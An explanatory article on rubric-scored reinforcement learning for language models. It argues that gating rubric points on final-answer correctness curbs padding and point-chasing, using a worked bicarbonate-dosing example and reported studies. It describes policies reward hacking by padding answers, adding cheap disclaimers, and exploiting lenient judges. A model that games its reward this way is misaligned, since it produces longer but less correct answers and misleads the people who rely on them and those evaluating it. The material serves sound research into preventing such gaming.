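# Gating rubric rewards on final-answer correctness to prevent padding and point-chasing

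## What is rubric-scored training, and what does an answer gate add?

Rubric-scored training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model attempts questions and a second model marks each attempt against a written checklist, called a rubric. The marks serve as the reward, so training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. AI developers began using the method in about 2025, mainly for questions that a plain right-or-wrong test handles badly, such as requests for medical advice or scientific explanation. Because the marks for separate items add up, an answer can score well while reaching the wrong result. An answer gate is meant to prevent this by withholding all rubric marks from an answer whose final result fails a check.

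### Learning from a group of answers

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes this question from its medical training data: how much sodium bicarbonate should a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) receive in the first four hours? The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, the unit for such doses) but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast carries its own risks.

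The policy, which is the language model in training, writes several answers to this question, with some randomness so that they differ. Each answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group. Suppose a group of four comes out like this:

- A recommends about 150 mEq and explains almost nothing.
- B is long. It works out the 780 mEq correctly, explains why doctors replace only part of it at first, then slips a decimal place and recommends 15 mEq.
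- C works out the 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it.
- D muddles the formula and recommends 40 mEq.

The simplest reward is an answer check, which compares the final dose with the reference. A gets 1 and the others get 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most research on rubric rewards uses, then turns these rewards into advantages. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the formula:

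$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and A_i is the advantage, which measures how far that reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations of the group. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Answer A's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes every token (word or piece of a word) in A somewhat more likely and every token in B, C and D somewhat less likely, within limits on how far one step can move the policy. Training then repeats the process with other questions. Guo and colleagues drew 16 answers per question and ran 10,400 steps.

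*OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G would give A an advantage of +1.5. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, doing so inflates the advantages on questions where nearly all the answers score alike. Every version compares answers within the group, so if all four answers had been wrong, all the rewards and advantages would have been 0, and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

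### Why a right-or-wrong reward was not enough

Answer checks have a strong record where they apply. Guo and colleagues rewarded their model DeepSeek-R1-Zero only for correct final answers and for following a prescribed format. In mathematics, a rule compared the model's boxed answer with the known one, and in programming, test cases checked its code. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

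They deliberately kept model-based scoring away from these reasoning tasks because they had seen it lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure, or while making it worse. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an extreme case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A language model was grading another model's mathematics, and the grades suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the grader scored at 100%. A rule that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit in this way.

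Such a rule only works on answers it can compare, though. The olympiad problems in the benchmark *FrontierScience* (2026) end in a number, an expression or a short phrase, so matching is enough to grade them. Its research problems have no such short answer, so a judge (a language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion) marks them against a ten-point rubric that also covers intermediate steps. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted about a million science questions and classed 545,000 as open-ended, with free-form answers that simple matching cannot mark. For example, two correct explanations of why a reaction slows down may share almost no wording.

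Even where answer matching works, it gives only one bit of information about what may be pages of reasoning. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". If the final answer is right, training also reinforces every wrong step in the reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues correct answers that rest on bad reasoning. The simplest example reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, which an answer check gives full reward. In the paper, a small model trained on a rubric-based score for the whole solution produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts on 62.6% of AIME problems, compared with 26.7% for the same model trained on final answers alone.

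Commercial developers now use both kinds of reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for easy-to-verify tasks, and rubric-guided data with a model as judge for hard-to-verify ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though the companies only partly document the practice.

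### Rubrics as Rewards

The method of Gunjal and colleagues is the usual starting point for this work. They gathered about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, and had a language model write a separate rubric for each question with the reference answer in view. The rubrics average 7.5 items. Every item belongs to one of four categories:

- Essential items are critical facts or safety checks, without which the answer is invalid.
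- Important items cover key reasoning and completeness.
- Optional items cover helpful style or extra depth.
- Pitfall items name common mistakes.

The rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven items. The two Essential items are the right formula and the dose of about 150 mEq. The three Important items are a reason for correcting only in part, a step-by-step calculation, and accurate use of the patient's data. One Optional item covers what the base deficit (a blood measurement used in the formula) indicates, and one Pitfall covers giving the full amount without mentioning the danger of overcorrection.

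Gunjal and colleagues turn the items into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation the judge gives a separate yes or no on each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it does not, and w_j is the item's weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They word the pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding the mistake earns the points. Other designs give pitfalls negative weights; in that case, as *RAR^2* (2026) sets out, those weights count in the numerator but not in the denominator. A reward that checks only the final answer fits the same formula, as a rubric with a single item.

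In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric with its category labels and gives one overall score from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. This avoids having to choose numerical weights, but makes it impossible to tell exactly how much each item counted.

Judges make mistakes under both schemes. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists their known biases, including higher marks for longer answers and poor marking of questions the judge could not solve itself. A rubric reduces some of these errors. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges of several sizes pairs of answers, one approved by clinicians and one deliberately spoiled. Every judge picked the better answer more often when it had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

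The training experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 16 sampled answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The main baseline used the same training, but its judge scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit aggregation did best overall. In relative terms, it scored up to 31% higher than the baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading rubrics by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Because HealthBench itself uses rubrics, a policy that has learned to cover checklist items would be expected to do well on it. The gain was modest on GPQA-Diamond, which comes closer to measuring whether the policy gets more answers right.

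The margin also shrinks when the baseline judge can see the reference answer. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy scored 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor the reference answer, and 31.7% when it had the reference answer. With rubrics written from the reference answer, the policy scored 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% it scored with physicians' rubrics. With rubrics written without the reference answer, it scored 32.0%. So a good part of the benefit seems to come from knowing the right answer, whether the judge receives it directly or through a rubric.

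Another of their comparisons bears more directly on gating. The policy scored 37.2% with all the criteria and their category labels, 37.2% without the Pitfall items, and 38.8% without the labels. Gunjal and colleagues consider these differences minimal, and suspect that a model writing a rubric cannot easily foresee the mistakes that matter. Marking some items as Essential did not visibly improve the score, at least in this test.

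### A thorough wrong answer and a brief right one

In the example of the four doses, the seven weights on the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3, of which the correct dose accounts for 1.0, or 19%. Answer B, with its slipped decimal, misses that item but meets all the others, so it scores 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. Answer A gets the dose right and avoids the pitfall, and scores 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36. Answer C has the formula and the calculation, and scores 0.32. Answer D scores 0.23 because it has a remark on the base deficit and avoids the pitfall by never proposing the full amount.

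| Answer | Answer check: reward (advantage) | Rubric score: reward (advantage) | Gated rubric score: reward (advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief, 150 mEq, right | 1 (+1.73) | 0.36 (−0.31) | 0.36 (+1.73) |
| B: thorough, 15 mEq, wrong | 0 (−0.58) | 0.81 (+1.69) | 0 (−0.58) |
| C: full 780 mEq, wrong | 0 (−0.58) | 0.32 (−0.48) | 0 (−0.58) |
| D: muddled, 40 mEq, wrong | 0 (−0.58) | 0.23 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.58) |

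With the rubric score as the reward, the only correct answer in the group has a negative advantage. Training makes it less likely and makes the long answer with a tenth of the right dose more likely, even though the judge marked every item correctly. Over many steps, a policy can learn from such comparisons to collect rubric items instead of solving the problem, a form of reward hacking known as point-chasing. The reward also encourages longer answers because, as *Eat Your Precision* (2026) observes, every extra sentence might satisfy one more item.

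One remedy keeps the sum and adds the answer check as a heavily weighted item. Chen and colleagues do this to keep rubric points from making up for a wrong final answer. A hard gate goes further by making the rubric points conditional on the check. In its simplest form, the reward is the rubric score if the final answer passes and 0 if it fails. *StructReward* (2026) applies the same idea to questions about images, counting its score for matching the reference reasoning only if the final answer is correct.

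As the last column of the table shows, the gate removes B's 4.3 points and returns A's advantage to +1.73. This is the same advantage A got from the answer check alone, because when only one answer in the group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of its reward. The rubric starts to affect the advantages when a second answer passes. If D had also reached 150 mEq and met every criterion, the gated rewards would have been 0.36, 0, 0 and 1, giving D an advantage of +1.62 and A only +0.05.

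## Why do added-up rubric points produce longer but not better answers?

Answer A from the bicarbonate example gives the right dose but explains almost nothing. Adding one correct sentence on what the base deficit indicates would raise its rubric score from 0.36 to 0.42, because the rubric has an item for that. Adding a sentence about the patient's diet or a false remark about potassium would leave the score unchanged, because no item covers either. Few sentences could lower the score; the most likely is one that proposes the full 780 mEq without a warning. The policy has no access to the rubric while it writes, so each added sentence is in effect a guess at what will score points. If good guesses raise the score and bad ones usually leave it unchanged, making more guesses raises the expected score.

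Adding more pitfalls to the rubric helps only partly, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer contains but not every way an answer can be false, misleading or beside the point. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) divides rubric items into presence-based and absence-based criteria. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and an absence-based criterion by being free of something, such as medical errors or invented details.

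Asking a model for longer answers can raise its rubric scores even without training. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. From concise to detailed, the median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 820 to 2,500 for the other. Both models' scores rose with length, even though an answer containing a listed safety-critical error gets no points. Some of that rise may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful.

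A reward can also make answers shorter. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes one that penalizes unsupported sentences and ignores missing content. Within a few training steps, one of the models trained on it gave much shorter answers, because a short answer has fewer sentences that could be unsupported.

### What the policy learns to add

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using rubrics from the public collection RubricHub. In each run, a single judge supplied the rewards, either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models that had no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

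With the weak judge, much of the apparent progress came from grading errors. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. Typically, the judge had accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or given credit for mentioning the right general topic. With the strong judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Answers also grew to only 2.8 times their original length, compared with 4.1 times with the weak judge.

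A better judge helps a good deal, but a problem with the rubric itself remains. To study it, the researchers had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The table shows how much of each category the policy satisfied before and after training with the strong judge.

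| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
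| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Scores improved most on safety disclaimers, which take one sentence and little knowledge of the case. They improved much less on specific facts, which carry almost half the weight. The policy seems to have learned to earn the easiest points first. But scores on the absence-based criteria fell by only two points, and scores on the criteria that require an error-free answer rose slightly, so other evidence is needed to show that the answers got worse.

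During training, average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the answers came to contain more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different points in training, since pooling the questions would mislead because hard ones have both low rubric scores and many errors. As an answer met more presence-based criteria, it tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of its claims that were incorrect hardly changed with the score (−0.01). Absence-based criteria had no such link with length or the number of claims. These results suggest that longer answers are not better partly because they accumulate errors as they say more, and the rubric rarely deducts anything for those errors.

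Judges from the three panel models saw each question with two answers, one from before training and one from after. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the scores given without the rubric rose after training from 4.56 to 5.63 for completeness, but fell from 4.85 to 4.00 for factual correctness, from 5.91 to 4.82 for relevance, and from 5.71 to 2.80 for conciseness. The overall quality score fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

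Part of this verdict against long answers was built into the instructions for the judges without a rubric. The instructions scored conciseness separately and based the score for factual correctness on the number of false claims, not their share. They also told the judges to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one. A policy that triples the length of its answers at a constant error rate will do badly under those rules. The rules are defensible, since a patient may act on any false claim. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once and describe the links between rubric, length and errors as correlations.

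### How easy points make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and offers a different diagnosis. On this account the main fault is in adding the criteria up, more than in what the rubric leaves out. If p_i is the probability that the policy meets criterion i, and w_i is the weight of that criterion, the expected reward (leaving penalties aside) is

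$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Making criterion i one percentage point more likely to be met raises the expected reward in proportion to w_i, however hard the criterion is. Suppose a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care has the same weight as a reminder to drink water. A small model can easily add the reminder but can't reliably do the clinical reasoning that the decision takes. A policy that gets the decision wrong can recover the lost points with reminders like this. The paper presents this as an argument about what the reward favors, not a proof of where training must end up.

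The argument's predictions can be tested without training a model. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them, and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. A paraphrase with the same meaning moved it by 1.1 points, which indicates the noise level. Naming a relevant item without saying anything about it added 7.3 points, while naming just the general topic added nothing. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, which is within the noise. An answer could therefore lose its most important recommendation and still score higher if it gained a bare mention of a relevant drug or disease.

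In the medical training experiments, the researchers measured rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, computed from criteria written for each case. Appropriateness measures whether a response suits the particular user. It is scored on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that were never used in training. When Qwen3-4B was trained with a summed rubric as the reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Both results are averages over three training runs.

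One test message reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained 4B policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

The size of the measured loss depends on which model grades the answers. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose grades agree with physicians' grades nearly as well as the average physician's do (0.62 against 0.65 on the benchmark's agreement measure), though noticeably less well on complex responses. A judge from the same model family as the training judge measured a loss of only 8 points. GPT-5.6-luna, from a third family, gave much lower grades throughout but also graded the trained policy far below the untrained model.

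### Four domains, and one that improved

The researchers repeated the experiment in science, dialogue and creative writing, with a separate policy for each domain. They compared the domains on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, includes only helpful material without repetition, and separates established claims from uncertain ones. They also repeated two of the edits: naming an item, and adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for.

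| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

The two edits distinguish gaining points by naming a concept from gaining them by adding real material. In medicine, naming a concept earns about a third as much as adding real material, so a policy can gain from either. Science criteria require steps such as deriving a threshold energy from a conservation law, and naming the concept doesn't satisfy them. Of the 300 naming edits, 195 left the science reward unchanged. The science policy has to write actual physics or chemistry to gain anything, but it still gains by writing more than the question needs.

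Writing is an exception to this pattern. Unrequested material earns nearly as much reward there as in medicine, and it makes the edited answers look more redundant than in any other domain, yet training improved appropriateness by 16 points. The researchers leave the reason open. They had suspected that writing policies weave new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but position made little difference when they compared equal amounts of material. Perhaps people who ask for a story prefer a longer one. Whatever the reason, a reward for extra material doesn't by itself determine whether the answers get worse.

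### Is length the cause?

The trained medical policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained model, so the researchers tested whether verbosity was the problem. They changed one thing at a time and left the wording of the criteria alone. The first eight trained variants below are from that comparison. ProRubric, the paper's own remedy, also rewrites the criteria into longer descriptions.

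| Medical policy (Qwen3-4B) | Length, characters | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed rubric | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed, half the length limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Summed, important criteria weighted up | 12,400 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Summed, weakest KL penalty | 12,700 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| Summed, medium KL penalty | 12,300 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
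| Summed, strongest KL penalty | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria in groups | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and improved appropriateness by one point. The KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting from the model it started as, restored most of the appropriateness at its strongest setting. But at that setting the policy hardly learned anything, and its coverage was less than two points above the untrained model's. Milder penalties lowered coverage without improving appropriateness. Giving the important criteria more weight didn't help either. That is a reason to doubt soft weighting, although the researchers tripled the weight of 13.5% of the criteria rather than putting a single heavy weight on the final answer.

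They conclude from this that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". The policy collects easy points by adding text, but a tighter length limit doesn't change which points are easy. With half the space, the policy can still fill its answer with easy items and bury the decision among them.

This is partly convincing. The ProRubric policy writes 44% more than the policy with the halved limit and scores almost ten points higher on appropriateness, so length can't be the whole explanation. When both the ProRubric and summed-rubric policies were limited to 2,048 tokens per answer, a judge without a rubric preferred ProRubric in 83% of the medical pairs that produced a clear winner.

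But even with the halved limit, answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The only summed-rubric policy that wrote close to the original length had also nearly stopped learning, so its recovery can't be credited to either change alone. Nobody has tested a policy that keeps its coverage gains while writing answers of 3,000 characters. The experiments rule out length as the sole cause, but it may still contribute, especially since some of the physicians' criteria directly penalize wordiness.

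### Grouping criteria that must hold together

If the sum is at fault, one can keep the criteria and change how they combine. ProRubric sorts each checklist into two to five groups, and a group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

Here I_k is the set of criteria in group k, q_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not, and w̃_k is the total weight of the group. Compared with a plain sum, improving on one criterion is worth less when the policy often misses the others in its group, and more when it usually meets them. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria and the policy meets each one independently. If it meets each of the other three half the time, improving on the fourth is worth half as much as in a plain sum (4 × 0.5³ = 0.5). If it meets each of them 90%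 of the time, improving on the fourth is worth almost three times as much as in a plain sum (4 × 0.9³ = 2.9).

Before training starts, a language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict per description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail the whole group. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups: recognizing an emergency, possible causes, expected tests, and clear communication. An answer fails the first group if it presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it contains.

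On the medical questions, ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage, compared with 26.0 and 32.1 for the summed rubric. Its reply to the message about the feverish baby was half as long and met both criteria. ProRubric did slightly worse than the summed rubric on ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad surveys of the literature.

The benefit doesn't seem to depend on the strict all-or-nothing rule, however. Partial credit within each group did about as well (36.3), and so did a single overall score for the unchanged checklist (the implicit aggregation of Gunjal and colleagues). In all these variants, no criterion earns points on its own. In science, the wording also mattered. ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while regrouping the original criteria or scoring them as a whole recovered at most 3.2.

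All of these medical policies remain well below the untrained model's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, so adding material can still earn more of them. There is also some support for Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubric lacks the right penalties. Adding one criterion to the summed rubric, which asked the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points. Regrouping the original criteria without rewording them raised it by 8.9. The added criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure, so the comparison favors it, but the two diagnoses look complementary.

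The final answer also still needs to be checked when criteria are grouped. Suppose one group of the bicarbonate rubric covers the formula, the calculation, the patient's data and the dose, and another covers the reason for partial correction, the base deficit and the pitfall. Answer B, which has a misplaced decimal, loses credit for the first group but keeps it for the second, scoring 0.36. Answer A has the right dose but no calculation or explanation, so it loses credit for both groups and scores 0, below the more thorough but wrong Answer B. A failure clause about the dose in the second group would also reduce B's score to 0, but then all four answers would score the same and the policy would learn nothing from them.

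### When is a longer answer padding?

A longer answer with a higher score may just be a better answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade all the answers. Within a single question, longer answers tended to get higher marks, with a median correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge. On its own, this correlation looks like a bias toward length.

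Between writers, however, longer answers earned almost no extra marks. Claude Sonnet 5's answers ran to about 520 characters and averaged 0.875 of full marks, while GPT-5.6 Luna's ran to about 230 and averaged 0.868. Luna's marks rose from 0.790 to 0.934 as it used more reasoning effort, though the length of its answers hardly changed. Lin's explanation is that, within a question, the answer that covers more of the criteria tends to be both longer and better, but a wordier style earns no extra marks.

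This doesn't contradict the training studies. Lin's writers were not learning from the marks, so they had no pressure to favor sentences that earn points. The examination rubrics also offered far fewer easy points, with at most four criteria, compared with about 26 per prompt in Mahmoud and colleagues' sample. Most came with an official answer, which mattered far more than the detailed criteria. On twelve of the questions, removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference to how well the judges agreed. Removing the official answer too cut their agreement from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and inflated the marks. The study is small and has no human markers, but it shows that a judge can reward completeness without rewarding wordiness.

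A rise in length during training is therefore weak evidence of padding. It also matters whether the added text helps the reader, and even a single judge can give conflicting verdicts on that. In the science runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the summed-rubric policy to the untrained model in 262 of 300 pairs. Yet at most 1% of the preferred answers passed its redundancy check, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. It apparently judged the extra completeness to be worth the extra reading. GPT-5.6-luna, by contrast, preferred the untrained model in about 90% of the pairs it decided.

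An answer can also be redundant without being wrong. The same science policy scored 44.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, up from 41.1% before training, though the result varied by several points between runs. The medical policy fell from 65.2% to 62.6% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Checking the final answer could catch the medical policy's extra mistakes, but it would pass a correct science answer no matter how much unneeded material it included.

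## How do soft weighting and hard gating differ in what they reward?

When a rubric reward includes an answer check, soft weighting lets a wrong answer keep its rubric points, while a hard gate takes them away. Most published rewards follow one of four formulas, which all use the same quantities. The answer check a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the rubric score s runs from 0 to 1. The final answer has weight w, and the rubric items have total weight W.

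### Four formulas

The additive reward counts the final answer as one more item on the checklist:

$$R_{\text{add}} = \frac{w\,a + W s}{w + W}$$

Chen and colleagues use this form in Dr. SCI, their method for training models on science questions. They say it keeps rubric points from making up for a wrong answer, but that depends on the weights. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about images and gives the final answer and the rubric half the reward each, so that w = W. It also treats pitfalls as a veto, so an answer that commits one loses both halves of the reward, even if the final answer is right.

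A capped reward limits what a wrong answer can collect. Chen and colleagues mention as an option that the reward should generally exceed 0.5 only when the final answer is correct. The simplest way to do this is to leave right answers alone and cut wrong ones off at 0.5:

$$R_{\text{cap}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{add}} & \text{if } a = 1 \\ \min(R_{\text{add}},\ 0.5) & \text{if } a = 0 \end{cases}$$

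The product multiplies the answer check by the rubric score:

$$R_{\text{prod}} = a\,s$$

*HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to search a large image by zooming in on parts of it. It multiplies a process score by a 0-or-1 check of the final answer. The process score covers five aspects of the search, such as whether the views the model chose support its answer. This product is a hard gate, because a right answer earns the full process score and a wrong one earns 0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) writes the same reward as a rule instead of a product. The gate also saves computation, because the training code can skip the process judge when the answer is wrong, as in *HaPRL*.

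A drawback of the product is that a right answer with a rubric score of 0 earns no more than a wrong one. The problem is worst when the second reward is also a yes or no. If it rewards brevity, for example, a correct but long answer gets nothing. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tried such a rule in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, and it did much worse than rewarding correctness alone.

The fourth formula avoids this by guaranteeing every right answer a base reward b and using the rubric only for a bonus:

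$$R_{\text{base}} = a\,\bigl(b + (1-b)\,s\bigr)$$

*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) sets b to 0.6 for mathematics problems that mostly end in a proof. A judge rates the reasoning from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 is enough for the full bonus, so a correct answer earns 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 or 1.0 in total. The paper gives wrong answers no reward because the judge's rating reflects how well the reasoning reads more than whether it is valid. Without a gate, a policy could earn reward by copying the claim it was supposed to prove and padding it with invalid steps. Li, Woo and colleagues use the same formula with b = 0.5 when there is one extra reward.

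*StructReward* has a variant in which wrong answers can still earn a small reward. A right answer earns a base of 0.25 and a bonus of up to 0.86 for its reasoning, and any answer in the required format earns another 0.10.

The formulas leave wrong and right answers with these ranges:

| Reward | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 to W/(w + W) | w/(w + W) to 1 |
| Capped | 0 to 0.5 at most | w/(w + W) to 1 |
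| Product | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Base plus bonus | 0 | b to 1 |

The base can substantially raise the advantage of a brief correct answer. In the version of the bicarbonate example where D also reaches 150 mEq and meets every criterion, the brief correct answer A has an advantage of only +0.05 under the product. With a base of 0.6, A's reward is 0.74 and D's is 1, and A's advantage rises to +0.69. The two wrong answers get 0 either way.

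### When the check is graded

Some checks return a grade, such as the share of tests a program passes, instead of a yes or no. Multiplying the rubric score by a grade is no longer a hard gate. An answer that is half right and meets the whole rubric earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while a fully right answer that meets 40% of the rubric earns 0.4.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compare adding and multiplying task success, R, and a brevity score, S. In the sum R + λS, raising S by a given amount adds λ times that amount to the reward, however bad the answer is. In the product RS, it adds R times that amount, so brevity adds nothing to a failed answer and half as much to a half-right answer as to a fully correct one. They call the product a continuous extension of gating and argue that it stops brevity from compensating for errors, as it can in a sum.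 That is true for complete failures, but a partly right answer can still make up for its errors by being brief, as the example of 0.5 against 0.4 shows.

A base reward b limits when a partly right answer can outscore a fully right one. With b = 0.6, a half-right answer earns at most 0.5, while a fully right one earns at least 0.6. In general, an answer graded below b always earns less than a fully right one.

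*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold instead. If an answer's grade on the task is below one half, its score on an auxiliary reward, such as one for brevity, can't exceed that grade. At one half or above, the auxiliary score counts in full. A program that passes 49% of its tests can earn at most 0.49 for brevity, while one that passes 50% can earn 1. If the task grade can only be 0 or 1, wrong answers can't earn any auxiliary reward, so the rule is a hard gate.

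*What Broke & Why* (2026) makes a case against the hard gate. Its argument is that a jump from 0 to 1 makes updates unstable near the boundary and gives no credit to an answer that is almost right. It proposes multiplying the extra rewards by a smooth function of the correctness score x:

$$g(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If x runs from 0 to 1, this gate is 0 at x = 0, about 0.31 at x = 0.5 and 0.73 at x = 1. Credit for almost-right answers is a stronger argument for the smooth gate than the lack of a jump. GRPO only compares the rewards of finished answers and never differentiates the reward formula, so a jump isn't a problem in itself. If the check can return only 0 or 1, the smooth gate is always either 0 or 0.73, which makes it a hard gate with a smaller bonus. Almost-right answers get partial credit only if the check can score them between 0 and 1.

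### How much must the answer weigh?

With a 0-or-1 check, both the product and the base-plus-bonus reward give every wrong answer 0. Under the additive reward, the ranking depends on the weights. The worst possible right answer meets no rubric items and earns w/(w + W). The best possible wrong answer meets all of them and earns W/(w + W). Every right answer therefore outscores every wrong one only if

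$$w > W$$

This dominance condition requires the final answer to weigh more than the whole rubric. At w = W, as in Tian and colleagues' even split, a correct answer that earns no rubric points ties at 0.5 with a wrong answer that earns all of them. An additive reward with w at least W needs no separate cap, since no wrong answer can exceed 0.5.

*Mental-R1* (2026), on training models for mental health assessment, gives a version of this condition for a reward that combines correctness and format. An answer gains or loses α for its format and η for its correctness. A correct answer in the wrong format beats a wrong answer in the right format only if η is greater than α.

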